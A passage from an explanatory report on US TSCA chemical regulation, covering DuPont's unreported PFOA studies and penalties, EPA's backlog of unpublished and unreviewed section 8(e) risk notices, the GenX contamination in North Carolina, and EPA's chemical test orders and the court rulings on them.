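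These companies may not all have concealed dangers deliberately. The reporting test calls for judgment, and EPA itself attributed some of the failures to misinterpretation. But the regulator misses the same information whether a company reads an uncertain rule in its own favour or hides a study on purpose. Compliance before 1991 was evidently poor among at least some of the companies best placed to comply.

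### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont took part in the programme and settled in October 1996. At the time it had an unreported study from 1981 that later led to the largest section 8(e) case.

The study concerned PFOA, a detergent-like chemical that DuPont bought from 3M and had used since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 DuPont tested pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct evidence in humans that PFOA passes from a mother to her fetus. By 1987 it also understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own community guideline of one part per billion. Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this.

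In 1997, under the plant's hazardous waste permit, EPA asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont answered within about a month but left out the 1981 data. EPA finally received the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents in a class action over contaminated drinking water.

EPA filed a complaint against DuPont in July 2004. That September, Bilott sent the agency blood tests of 12 people living near the plant. Their levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, compared with a national average of about 5. EPA filed a second complaint in December. During the settlement talks, DuPont delivered 41 boxes of papers, and EPA found three more rat studies from 1997 in them that it thought the company should have reported.

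In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the payment the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under any environmental law. Seven of the eight counts were under section 8(e). DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*.

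The penalty could in theory have been far larger. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo from EPA's head of enforcement to the Environmental Appeals Board, put the maximum for the 1981 data alone at $183.8 million. DuPont had withheld the data for 7,204 days between June 1981 and March 2001, and the maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 after January 1997.

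Nakayama gave two main reasons for accepting so much less. The severe formula applied only if EPA could prove that DuPont's silence had directly disrupted the agency's work, and no judge had ever awarded EPA the maximum penalty for every day of a section 8(e) violation. DuPont would have argued that it had already submitted similar results in animals and that the human data merely confirmed them. If the judge had agreed, the figure would have fallen to $6.1 million. A judge might also have counted only the five years before the complaint, which would have left $16.6 million. By the same arithmetic, winning both arguments would have reduced the figure to less than $1 million.

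The Compliance Audit Program, an amnesty meant to clear up old violations, had also damaged EPA's case on a later one, involving drinking water. The agency issued notices, letters, amendments and "enforcement waivers" over five years while it worked out what companies should report about contamination. DuPont claimed that one waiver covered its water tests. The judge said at a hearing that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA feared that it would recover nothing on that count.

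The harm from the delay is hard to measure because scientists learned much more about PFOA in the following years. The level at which people near the plant qualified for clean water fell from 150 parts per billion in 2002 to 0.5 in 2006 and 0.07 in 2017. According to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the agency based these limits on site-specific information, including what it gathered through the settlement. Earlier reporting might therefore have led to earlier protection, by an unknown number of years.

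In the largest of the environmental projects, DuPont was to spend $5 million testing whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. The tests proved harder than expected, and in 2013, eight years after the settlement, the remaining $1.5 million went to laboratory instruments for two universities.

### Penalties at 3M and Hewlett-Packard

3M, which had sold PFOA to DuPont for decades, settled with EPA in April 2006. The company had agreed to audit its own TSCA compliance and pay penalties negotiated in advance. EPOnline's *3M To Pay $1.5 Million Penalty For TSCA Violations* (2006) reported that 3M reviewed 28 business units and facilities and paid $1,521,481 for 244 counts. EPA's *3M Company Settlement* (2006) states that 3M disclosed all the violations voluntarily and neither admitted nor denied them.

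These counts included failures to notify EPA of new chemicals as well as late "substantial risk information", according to Nexreg's *3M agrees to pay EPA $1.5M in chemical case*, which relays a local business paper. The penalty averaged about $6,200 a count, close to what companies had paid in 1991 for an overdue animal study.

Hewlett-Packard got similar protection. After EPA brought a complaint in 1998 over other parts of TSCA, the company agreed to audit its facilities, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. Among other violations, the audit found nine reports that the company should have filed under section 8(e). EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each of the nine would have been a million-dollar case without the cap.

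There is a reasonable case for such discounts. EPA had no other way of finding these reports, and a company will not search its files if every discovery costs it a million dollars. But the discounts also let a company wait to see whether anyone notices, and still pay a small penalty if it comes forward before EPA finds out.

### Whether the penalties deter

A penalty should be compared with what the company gained by staying silent. DuPont's cash penalty comes to about $520,000 for each of the nearly 20 years it withheld the 1981 data. If staying silent protected more than that in annual profit, across all the products that depended on PFOA, then it was profitable before counting the cost of any lawsuits.

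DuPont's gain from not filing is the business it would have lost if customers, workers or regulators had reacted to the news, and no one has a reliable figure for that. It would be wrong to count all of its Teflon sales, because a section 8(e) notice does not ban anything and DuPont might have gone on selling the same products after filing one.

Under EPA's penalty policy, a penalty should never be smaller than the benefit of the violation. In the DuPont case, the agency used its existing methods for reporting violations and concluded that the benefit was much smaller than the penalty. That conclusion depends heavily on which benefits the methods count. A company saves about $5,100 by not preparing a notice, but keeping a product's reputation for another decade could be worth thousands of times more.

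The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. A company that expects EPA to catch it one time in four will be deterred only if the penalty is at least four times its gain. The cases suggest that the chance is low. EPA learned of the 1981 data from a lawyer who was suing DuPont, and of the Elementis study from a newspaper. 3M and Hewlett-Packard discovered their violations through their own audits. Other consequences, above all damages in court, add to the deterrent, but the fear of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to hide a study.

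There is some evidence that companies respond to enforcement. Nakayama reported a significant increase in section 8(e) notices and voluntary submissions after the first DuPont complaint, although he gave no numbers and was at the time asking the Board to approve the settlement. There is stronger evidence from the aftermath of the Hewlett-Packard case, when EPA changed its policy so that it could penalise more failures to notify it of chemical exports, a separate duty under TSCA. The industry's trade association then asked for a coordinated effort, and companies disclosed more than 10,000 such violations. They seem to have known where to look, or to have been able to find out quickly once they had a reason to.

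The effect on DuPont itself is less clear. It signed another consent agreement with EPA in December 2010, and the docket, EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company* (2010), lists an attachment of studies the company had designated as reportable under section 8(e).

Section 8(e) penalties on the scale of the DuPont settlement are hard to find from 2020 to 2026. More of the visible enforcement concerns a related duty to report how much of each chemical a company makes or imports. The Center for Environmental Health (CEH), an advocacy group, reached agreements with 15 companies that had failed to report imports. Its lawyer Bob Sussman, a former senior EPA official, said that EPA had not identified any of these violations and had not imposed penalties after CEH reported them.

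Private groups can do this because TSCA lets citizens sue companies that break its reporting rules. Even a settlement without a penalty can be expensive, and National Law Review warns companies that campaigners may use a settlement to demand a role in wider audits, which could expose further violations. Citizen suits are less promising for section 8(e), because outsiders may notice imported chemicals in ports and customers' warehouses, but an unreported rat study can sit in one company's files without anyone else knowing it exists.

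## What the regulator does with the notices

When K-40's maker files its notice electronically, the notice goes straight into the Chemical Information System, EPA's internal archive for documents that companies submit under TSCA. A paper notice takes about two days to get there. According to a statement of 3 February 2022 (EPA, 2022), staff then enter the main facts in a database, including the species, dose, length of exposure and effect, and a contractor may also summarise the notice for later assessments if it has enough detail.

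EPA staff then screen the notice to decide whether it deserves closer work and which other offices or agencies should see it. The K-40 notice might go to OSHA, for example, because mechanics breathe the solvent at work. EPA explains in its 2026 filing that this screening is not a risk assessment, and the screeners do not consider other toxicity data on the chemical or any information about exposure. EPA may also write back to the company. According to an archived page on its evaluations, EPA most often asks what the chemical is, how people use it, who comes into contact with it and what the company has already done about the risk.

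EPA's last step is to publish the notice. If the company has made no confidentiality claims, EPA posts the notice on ChemView without contacting the company again. Otherwise, it posts a version without the confidential parts, which for K-40 might include its name. ChemView opened in 2013, but from 2001 EPA published a table of new notices every two weeks, according to an earlier filing it made with the White House budget office.

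EPA's scientists can use the data in a notice in several ways, though the notice does not oblige the agency to do anything about K-40. If another company wants to sell a new solvent with a similar structure and has no test results for it, EPA can "read across" from K-40 and assume that the new solvent may also damage the liver. EPA also uses notices to decide which chemicals need more tests, and as evidence when it reviews existing chemicals. The notices vary in quality, from full laboratory reports to short memos with preliminary findings on substances that nobody sells yet.

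### How many notices arrive

EPA received 25,222 initial notices between January 1977 and mid-December 2025, including those from the Compliance Audit Program. From 2022 to 2024 it received an average of 552 a year, compared with 343 in its previous estimate. EPA does not explain the increase, which could equally reflect more testing or more danger.

Only about 35 companies a year file these notices, averaging 16 each. Nearly all are large or medium-sized, because most reportable results come from toxicity tests that small companies can't afford. The notices therefore come mostly from companies that do a lot of testing, and these are not necessarily the ones with the most dangerous products.

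EPA receives far fewer voluntary notices than it used to. *Basic Information*, another archived EPA page, puts the total at about 1,500 by September 2006, an average of at least 50 a year. The agency now receives about five a year.

EPA budgets 7.1 hours of staff time for each electronic notice, while the company submitting it spends about 50. EPA's total is 3,963 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and costs $499,298. Companies together spend about $2.8 million a year. The programme is cheap, but with so few staff it can stop working when one person leaves.

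### Three years without publication

EPA posted 481 notices on ChemView in 2017 and 569 in 2018, but only one between January 2019 and November 2021. The news site The Intercept revealed the gap in *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals*, which relied on two EPA scientists who feared retribution and asked not to be named. They said that companies had kept filing throughout and that EPA had received at least 1,240 reports, some of them about cancer or damage to the nervous system.

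EPA explained that one employee had posted the notices, largely by hand, and had retired in December 2018. It said colleagues who might have taken over were busy publishing documents about new chemicals, because the head of EPA had promised a senator to make that programme more transparent. The Intercept reported that some staff had also moved to work on an online tool, known inside EPA as the "pizza tracker", that lets companies follow their applications for new chemicals. EPA acknowledged giving the tracker priority, but denied shifting money to it specifically from the notices.

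The retirement explains well enough why EPA stopped posting the notices when it did, but not why EPA left the work undone for three years under two presidents. Part of the reason may be that the Act does not require EPA to post them. Eve Gartner of Earthjustice, an environmental law group, suspected that the chemical industry had lobbied for the halt, though this was an inference about motive. Members of the public could still request copies from EPA's document centre, but that was little help to people who did not know the notices existed.

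A more serious dispute was over whether anyone at EPA read the notices. The two scientists said that the notices went only into an internal database that was hard to search, so little or none of the information reached the agency's chemical assessments. "We don't look at them. We don't evaluate them," one said. EPA called this inaccurate and said that staff promptly reviewed every notice to decide how much concern it warranted. It conceded that its database could be "cumbersome".

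Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a group that represents whistleblowers at EPA, asked the agency for the missing notices and for records explaining the halt. It sued in January 2022, after two months without a response (Crunden, 2022, *EPA’s failure to disclose chemical health risks draws ire*). Bob Sussman, a former EPA official who later represented CEH, told Crunden that the notices might contain evidence needing immediate attention "for all we know".

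EPA began posting again on 25 January, three weeks after PEER filed its complaint. PEER's *EPA Belatedly Posts Industry Chemical Safety Warnings* (2022) credits the lawsuit. The timing supports that, although EPA had already said the previous November that it would try to resume posting when it had the resources. In a progress report on 21 November 2022, EPA (2022) said it had published more than 3,300 notices from the missing three years and would try to post new ones within a week of receiving them.

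That is far more than the 1,240 the scientists had counted. Their count works out to about 440 a year, in line with the number of initial notices EPA usually receives. EPA's larger figure probably includes the follow-up reports that companies send as their studies progress.

### The backlog of 2025

EPA may publish a notice without having assessed it. On 10 October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 notices awaiting review and routing to other parts of the agency. The backlog had been growing for four years. Staff marked 920 of the notices, nearly a third, as high interest and distributed them. To prevent another backlog, EPA now sorts incoming notices by subject, alerts roughly 65 contacts across the agency and emails staff each week about notices that may bear on their work.

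The 2026 filing, however, states that EPA reviews all incoming notices "shortly after receipt". EPA may count logging a notice and entering its data as a review, in which case the backlog may have affected only later steps. But according to the same filing, EPA sets priorities and identifies referrals during the initial screening, and more than 3,000 notices seem to have been waiting for that screening. At 552 a year, that many initial notices would take over five years to arrive, though the total may include follow-up reports.

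The claim of prompt review may well be true of notices received since October 2025. It can't be true of the four years before that, which began at about the time EPA was denying the two scientists' account. The scientists may have exaggerated when they said that nobody looked at the notices, but they seem to have been closer to the truth than the agency's spokesperson about whether the information reached the people who needed it. The 2025 announcement is also one-sided. It credits the Trump administration with the improvement and dates the backlog to the previous four years, without mentioning that EPA had stopped posting notices during Trump's first term.

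Notices pile up because the Act requires companies to submit them but does not require EPA to process them, according to Richard Engler, a former EPA scientist whose remarks are reproduced in Bergeson & Campbell's *James V. Aidala and Richard E. Engler, Ph.D., Quoted in Bloomberg Article* (2025). EPA can therefore leave a notice unread for four years without breaking the law, while a company that misses its 30-day deadline risks a penalty of up to $49,772 a day.

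The lack of a deadline probably affected where EPA put its staff. A company waiting to start making a new chemical will complain if EPA's 90-day review is late. Nobody is waiting in the same way for EPA to read a section 8(e) notice, because the company that sent it has done its duty and the people at risk usually don't know about it.

### GenX

DuPont developed GenX to replace PFOA, the chemical whose dangers it had failed to report. GenX is a process for making Teflon-like plastics, and people also use the name for the two main chemicals involved. Like PFOA, these chemicals are PFAS, a large family of fluorinated chemicals that break down extremely slowly.

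This time DuPont did report, filing its first section 8(e) notice on GenX in April 2006 and a total of 16 by 2013. According to The Intercept's *A Chemical Shell Game* (2016), the notices described animal experiments that found many of the problems already associated with PFOA, including liver and kidney changes, reproductive effects and cancer. Chemours, which DuPont split off in 2015 to take over this business, replied that it had tested GenX extensively and that the data suggested the chemical did not cause cancer in humans.

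EPA did take some action to protect the public, although The Intercept later wrote that it had taken none. DuPont applied in 2008 to make the two chemicals commercially, and in January 2009 EPA allowed it to do so only under an order that required it to capture or recycle 99 per cent of the chemicals, rather than release them into air or water, and to carry out further animal tests.

But a timeline by the North Carolina broadcaster WRAL shows that the order exempted GenX that formed as a by-product of other processes. Since at least 1980, DuPont's Fayetteville Works plant had been discharging by-product GenX into the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington and the surrounding counties.

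In the summer of 2012, two EPA scientists, Mark Strynar and Andrew Lindstrom, took samples from the river to find out what had replaced PFOA. Their team of ten scientists from five institutions needed more than a year to work out the structures of the chemicals they found. Other EPA staff already had the information. DuPont had at first claimed the identity of GenX as confidential but had dropped the claim by 2011. Nobody announced this, and the two scientists did not know. The formula was also in a brochure on DuPont's website, where a doctoral student in Europe found it after a tip from a DuPont employee.

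Researchers found an average of 631 parts per trillion of GenX in water sampled at one treatment plant in 2013. Tests the following year showed that treatment removed very little of it. State regulators had no reason to expect GenX in the water, because DuPont had told them in 2010 that it would send the new material away for incineration. In June 2015, officials heard at a meeting with the company that it no longer discharged the compounds into the river.

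Most residents learned about GenX in June 2017, when the Wilmington StarNews began a series on the contamination. North Carolina's environment secretary told a public meeting that Chemours was not breaking the law, since EPA did not list GenX as a pollutant. Chemours announced five days later that it would capture the wastewater. The announcement came less than two weeks after the first article and eleven years after DuPont's first notice. Levels in the river then fell.

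The state also had to decide how much GenX was safe to drink. In June 2017 its health officials set a threshold of 71,000 parts per trillion. In July, after consulting EPA's scientists, they cut it to 140. The new figure was based on DuPont's mouse studies from 2008 and 2010. EPA had held those studies for years, but nobody had turned them into advice that a state official or a water company could use.

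EPA did this in October 2021, in EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021). It estimated the daily dose that a person could take in over a lifetime without appreciable harm. The starting point was a study in which female mice showed no harmful liver effects at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. After statistical modelling and an adjustment for the difference in size between mice and people, the equivalent human dose was 0.01 milligrams. EPA then divided by 3,000 to allow for what it didn't know:

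| Reason for the safety margin | Factor |
|---|---|
| Some people are more sensitive than others | 10 |
| People may be more sensitive than mice | 3 |
| The mice received the chemical for only part of their lives | 10 |
| Data are missing, for example on the immune system | 10 |

The result was about 0.000003 milligrams per kilogram a day, far below the dose behind North Carolina's figure.

The Intercept reported that EPA based this assessment largely on section 8(e) notices. According to EPA, however, DuPont submitted its studies with the 2008 applications, under the 2009 order, and under section 8(e). The order had required both the mouse study that produced the final number and the two-year rat study that found tumours, although DuPont evidently reported the cancer findings in its section 8(e) notices as well.

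GenX is therefore weaker evidence for the reporting duty than it first appears. EPA ordered the most important study, which DuPont might otherwise never have done, and would have received the results under that order even without the reporting duty. The notices did add some information. In March 2021 Chemours reported that about 80 per cent of blood samples from workers at one of its foreign plants had tested positive for one of the GenX chemicals, and EPA took this into account within seven months.

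GenX might still have reached the river even if EPA had read the notices sooner. They described the chemical's effects on animals, but the urgent fact was that people were drinking it. To discover that, someone at EPA had to connect the animal studies with a discharge that DuPont had not highlighted and that EPA's own order had exempted. An alert to the agency's water office might have led someone to ask where the chemical was going. EPA's new alerts, which did not exist then, may make such a connection more likely.

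It is also unclear how much harm GenX did. The contaminated water reached more than a million people in North Carolina, according to The Intercept. Researchers tested the blood of 344 Wilmington residents in 2017 and 2018 and found no GenX above the lowest level they could reliably report. But they took the samples after Chemours had begun to control the discharge, and DuPont had reported that GenX leaves the body within about a day. The tests therefore can't show how much GenX residents had in their blood when levels in the river were high.

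Cleaning up took much longer than stopping the discharge. A court-backed settlement with the state in February 2019 required Chemours to cut its emissions drastically and provide replacement water to thousands of households with contaminated wells, according to North Carolina DEQ's *GenX Investigation*. In 2024 EPA set a national limit for GenX in drinking water. The limit is 10 parts per trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*, which is less than a sixtieth of the average that researchers found in 2013. EPA proposed to withdraw the limit in May 2026 (EPA, 2026).

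### Whether the notices do any good

EPA's main evidence that the notices work is what companies have told it. In its 2026 filing, EPA writes that many companies acted in direct response to the results they reported. They warned workers and customers, rewrote labels and safety data sheets, changed how they made or handled the chemical, or paid for more studies. Some stopped making or using the chemical, temporarily or permanently.

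These are the right things to do after finding a danger, and some companies probably did them, but the evidence is weak. EPA does not give the number of companies or say how many reported a danger and did nothing. The accounts come from the companies themselves, which had an interest in telling their regulator that they had acted responsibly, especially when EPA asked them in follow-up letters what they had done.

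The reporting duty also may not have caused these changes. EPA attributes them to the toxicity and exposure data, which a company has whether or not it must report them. A careful manufacturer that found liver damage in its rats might have rewritten its labels without section 8(e). It is plausible that some companies acted because they had to report, since a manager who has told EPA about a danger will find it hard to explain to a court later why the label did not mention it. However, EPA offers no comparison that would show how often this happens.

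PFOS, a relative of PFOA that 3M made, is a better-documented case. In March 2000, 3M sent EPA a paper on how PFOS and related chemicals spread through the environment, as a supplement to its earlier section 8(e) notices (*TSCA 8(e) Supplemental Notice*, 2000). Later that year, after negotiations with EPA, 3M announced that it would stop making these chemicals. EPA issued two rules restricting their future use in 2002, according to an archived page on PFAS.

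Here the information went to EPA, and production stopped soon afterwards. Yet 3M appears to have filed the earlier notices in November 1980, almost 20 years before, judging by their reference numbers. Those notices may have contained much less alarming results, so the delay doesn't prove that EPA overlooked a clear warning. 3M also had its own reasons to act, because it had found traces of PFOS in the blood of the general population and could expect lawsuits. The notices contributed to the phase-out, but nobody can say how much.

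Publication also lets outsiders find what EPA has missed or left alone. In 2019 The Intercept searched ChemView and found section 8(e) notices on 40 new PFAS, with effects in animals that ranged from convulsions to cancer. It reported two years later that all 40 had been allowed onto the market and remained unregulated. EPA may have been right about some of them, since a hazard in animals may not be a risk at the levels people encounter. But journalists could question EPA's handling of these chemicals only because the notices were public, and for most of the three years after the 2019 search, new notices were not available to the public.

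EPA could get the best evidence by taking a random sample of the 25,222 notices and checking how many led to a warning, a test order, a restriction or a change at the company, and how long each took. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, has made a narrower suggestion that EPA use the notices to check its past decisions on new chemicals. EPA replied that it had done this kind of analysis before and planned to do so again soon. The results could show how often a company's later tests revealed a danger that EPA had missed when it let the chemical onto the market.

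## Ordering tests when nobody has the information

A company that has never tested its product has nothing to report in a section 8(e) notice. In its 2026 filing, EPA describes the burden on most small companies as "effectively zero", which also means that EPA learns almost nothing from them about the chemicals they make.

### Whether the duty discourages testing

Section 8(e) may even give companies a reason not to test at all. The argument has four premises:

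1. A company must report a danger it knows about, but it does not have to look for one.
2. Testing costs money, whatever the result.
3. A bad result costs the company far more, because it must file a notice that customers and lawyers can read.
4. A good result brings the company little benefit.

If all four are true, a company that considers only its own costs will leave its chemicals untested.

GAO reported in June 2005 that tests could take over a year and that some cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Only about 15 per cent of the notices that companies filed before making a new chemical included health or safety test data. When EPA asked for such data on a chemical with an uncertain market, the company often dropped the chemical, because it might never earn back the cost of the tests.

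Good test results may be valuable to a company, because they can help it win customers, defend itself in court or argue against a stricter limit. Elementis and its partners paid for the Mundt study largely because they faced the prospect of such a limit. But these reasons apply mainly when a chemical is already under suspicion.

Liability also gives companies some reason to test. American courts often ask what a manufacturer should have known, so a company can lose a lawsuit over a danger it never investigated. But an injured worker usually has to prove that the chemical caused the illness, which is hard if nobody has studied the chemical. Customers can also demand data, though a garage that buys a few drums of K-40 has little power to get it.

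Foreign law probably matters more. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2009) contrasts TSCA with European Union law, which generally makes companies provide data on their chemicals' health effects. A company that sells K-40 in Europe may therefore have to produce data whatever American law requires, and it must report to EPA any results that meet the section 8(e) test. This does not help with chemicals sold only in the United States, and it brings EPA only the alarming results, although EPA officials told GAO that reassuring ones would help them improve the models they use to predict toxicity.

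In 1998 EPA searched for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. It looked for six kinds of information that governments had agreed were necessary for a first assessment. Only 7 per cent of the chemicals had all six, and 43 per cent had none. Companies may have held unpublished data. These results also don't establish that the reporting duty discouraged testing, because the cost of tests and the lack of any general requirement to run them could by themselves explain the missing data.

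### Testing by regulation, 1976 to 2016

Section 4 of the 1976 Act let EPA require companies to test a chemical, but the agency had to write a regulation each time. It first had to make findings about either the chemical's risk or how much of it companies produced and how much reached people or the environment.

In *A near-sisyphusian task*, a 2011 article for the Environmental Defense Fund, Denison called this a "Catch-22". EPA could rarely show that a chemical might be dangerous, because it lacked the data the tests would provide. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, an article from a law firm rather than an environmental group, also describes EPA as having needed the information it was trying to collect.

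EPA therefore relied mostly on production and exposure. It considered production substantial at a million pounds a year, and human exposure substantial at 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. But EPA often did not know how many people a chemical reached. It could require companies to report on production and use and to hand over unpublished studies, but only by writing separate regulations. For one group of 19 chemicals, it issued those regulations in 2006, proposed requiring tests in 2008 and made the requirement final in January 2011.

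The courts let EPA order tests without first proving that a chemical was dangerous. The leading case concerned 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that manufacturers use up in making other chemicals. Consumers never encounter it, but EPA was worried about skin contact among roughly 400 workers. Animal studies suggested that the acid might harm the liver and the fetus, and chemicals with a similar structure had caused cancer in animals. The Chemical Manufacturers Association replied that the workers wore gloves, and submitted a survey of glove use and a study of how well gloves kept the chemical out.

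In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (Wald, 1988), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the testing rule. Industry had argued that EPA must show that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. The court required only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting one. Testing needed less certainty than restrictions because Congress had allowed testing when a chemical "may present" a risk, but restrictions only when it "presents or will present" one.

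The court also let EPA infer exposure from how companies made and used the chemical, without documenting cases of skin contact. Even a single exposure could justify testing if EPA had a more-than-theoretical basis for thinking that one dose might be harmful. But the court ruled against EPA in holding that TSCA requires judges to examine the evidence for a testing rule more searchingly than they do for most agency decisions, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Chemical Mfrs. Ass'n v. EPA* (1988).

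This standard of proof made the circularity less severe than critics sometimes suggest, but EPA still needed some evidence of both toxicity and exposure. The procedure was also slow, even when the agency won. A committee of government scientists recommended 2-ethylhexanoic acid for testing in May 1984, and EPA received the last results in June 1988, four months before the court ruled.

### How few chemicals EPA tested

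In 1990 GAO found that EPA had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since the Act passed, and had not finished assessing those. According to GAO, by 2005 EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. It had issued testing rules for 185.

EPA officials told GAO that a testing rule could take two to ten years. In 1994 they had estimated that each rule cost the agency about $68,500 to $234,000. That is roughly the price of one large animal study, so money alone does not explain why EPA wrote so few rules. The effort of making the findings, taking public comments and preparing for a lawsuit probably mattered more.

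EPA looked for ways around the procedure. In 1979 it began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies, but in 1984 a federal court in New York ruled that EPA could not use them to avoid writing rules. EPA then adopted formal consent agreements, which it believed it could enforce. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, and by 2005 they covered about 60 chemicals. The agreements worked only if companies were willing to negotiate.

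A larger voluntary programme began in 1998. EPA invited companies to provide basic data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals and promised to require tests on any that no company volunteered to cover. Companies did not volunteer to cover more than 300. EPA proposed to require tests on 37 of these in 2000, but after more than five years it could make the necessary findings for only 17, and it later dropped one of those. With another rule in January 2011, EPA had required tests on a total of 30 chemicals in over a decade.

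The voluntary programme still produced far more data than the compulsory rules did. But EPA could not carry out its threat against companies that did not join, and those companies may have realised this.

GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2013) reports that EPA had increased its efforts and required tests on 34 chemicals since 2009. Rules took three to five years to finish, and companies then needed two to two and a half years to do the testing. A regulator who suspected in 2009 that a chemical was harmful might have had no results until 2016.

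### What Congress changed in 2016

The Lautenberg Act lets EPA require tests by order when it finds that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk. The Environmental Defense Fund's marked-up statute shows that EPA must still write a rule if it bases the requirement on the chemical's production and exposure instead. But EPA's web page *TSCA Section 4 Test Orders* describes orders as available on either ground.

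Congress also gave EPA the power to obtain information by rule, order or consent agreement without first making a finding of risk. EPA can use this power when it needs the information to review a new chemical, evaluate an existing one, carry out existing restrictions, meet another federal agency's needs or assess a chemical made only for export. For a chemical that EPA is already evaluating, this removes the circular requirement to find risk before obtaining the information needed to assess it.

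The Act limits this power for chemicals that EPA has not yet chosen to evaluate. EPA can order tests to help it decide whether a chemical should be a priority, but it must make that decision within 90 days of receiving the results. It also can't use such orders to require a minimum set of data for chemicals generally. Denison had wanted companies to provide a minimum set as a condition of selling any chemical. Congress did not go that far, so a chemical that nobody suspects of harm can remain untested.

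When EPA uses the new power, it must publish a statement of need. The statement has to identify the missing information, describe how EPA used the information it already had, and justify any test on vertebrate animals. If EPA issues an order, it must also explain why it did not choose a rule or a consent agreement.

The Act also requires tiered testing, in which EPA starts with simple tests or a review of existing information and uses the results to decide whether to require more. EPA can skip this step if what it already knows justifies an advanced test. For K-40, it might begin by asking whether the solvent damages DNA in cells and how easily it passes through skin, and require a long cancer study in rats only if those results were worrying.

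Before requiring an animal test, EPA must consider existing toxicity data, computer models and automated tests on cells. It must also consider the relative cost of different methods and whether laboratories will have the staff and facilities to do the work. Several companies can share one study and divide the cost. A company can also rely on another's data instead of repeating the test, but it normally has to pay part of the cost.

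### Fifteen chemicals

EPA issued its first order in March 2020, nearly four years after the law changed. The order required makers of a violet pigment to measure how well the pigment dissolves and how much of its dust workers breathe. In January 2021 EPA ordered tests on seven chlorinated compounds and two flame retardants, and in March 2022 it issued further orders for eight of the nine.

EPA has also issued test orders for five PFAS. It divided PFAS into groups and planned to begin by testing representative chemicals from 24 of them, so that results for one chemical could help it judge others. The first order came in June 2022, for an ingredient of firefighting foam (National Law Review has an account), and the fifth in October 2024.

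In April 2026 EPA's *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* contained 15 chemicals and no PFAS order later than the fifth. Even if each of the five orders covers a different group, 19 groups still have no order. When EPA issued the fifth order, National Law Review reported that the agency was expected to issue ten PFAS orders a year, at a total annual cost of $1,571,000. That is about $157,000 an order, which would not pay for many long animal studies.

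Results have been slow too. The third PFAS order, from August 2023, gave companies 446 days to finish the first tier of tests, according to National Law Review's *Regulatory Developments*. The fifth gave them 390 days for a basic first-tier test of how the chemical reacts with water. Both deadlines had passed by the end of 2025, yet the April 2026 list shows no completed study for any of the five PFAS. It shows studies or acceptable existing data for only three of the other ten chemicals. EPA may have received results that it had not yet reviewed or added to the list.

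Congress meant to make testing easier, but so far EPA has used the new power on fewer chemicals a year than the old one. It used the old power on 185 chemicals by 2005, or about six a year, and has used the new one on fewer than two a year since 2016. The comparison is rough, because one old rule could cover many chemicals and some of the new orders require a long series of tests.

EPA attributes the delay partly to the work it does before issuing an order. One order often applies to several companies, and EPA has to identify each one and find a contact there. It also tries to settle confidentiality claims that would stop it from publicly linking a company to the chemical, so these claims can delay testing.

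Industry lawyers complain that EPA orders tests without paying enough attention to existing data. Bergeson & Campbell, commenting on the fifth PFAS order, was surprised that EPA had chosen a chemical that already had so much data. Companies can submit existing studies instead of running new ones, and EPA has accepted some. In April 2021, it cancelled one of the tests it had ordered on a flame retardant after receiving an adequate study. Using orders this way is sensible because they can bring out studies that EPA did not know existed, but it is less efficient for the companies, which have to respond to a demand that EPA might not have made if it had known about the data.

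### The quail test

The first court ruling on the new power came in July 2024 and concerned a test on birds of 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid that companies use to make other chemicals. EPA had made the chemical a high priority for evaluation in December 2019, which gave the agency until June 2023 to finish. In March 2022, EPA ordered seven companies to test its long-term effects on earthworms and northern bobwhite quail. The quail would receive the chemical continuously in their food.

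The Vinyl Institute, a trade group acting for the companies, agreed to arrange the tests but challenged the quail test in court. Two animal welfare groups, the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine and PETA, supported the challenge. Environmental Defense Fund and National Wildlife Federation (2023) defended EPA, arguing that before 2016 the agency rarely had adequate or timely information when it regulated toxic chemicals.

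*Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Henderson, 2024) cancelled the order and sent the matter back to EPA. The main dispute was over which evidence the court could consider. EPA had kept part of its file from the public, including spreadsheets on alternatives to animal tests and an estimate that the quail study would cost $288,283. The Vinyl Institute saw this material only after it sued. EPA argued that the court should consider the whole file and that the companies could have asked for it earlier.

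The court refused to consider the unpublished part. Judges uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. If EPA had written a rule, the public could have seen all the evidence for it, and Henderson saw no sign that Congress wanted to let EPA rely on secret evidence when it chose an order instead. EPA could still use other public documents, such as its 119-page plan for evaluating the chemical. The court then examined whether EPA had met each of its duties:

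| EPA's duty | The court's decision |
|---|---|
| Explain how existing information led to the order | Not met. EPA discussed a 1979 study of chick embryos, but did not explain why studies of mammals could not answer the question for birds. |
| Justify testing vertebrates | Not met. EPA asserted that no alternative would work, without naming those it had considered. |
| Use tiered testing | Not met. EPA did not have to run screening tests first, but it had not adequately explained its review of existing information. |
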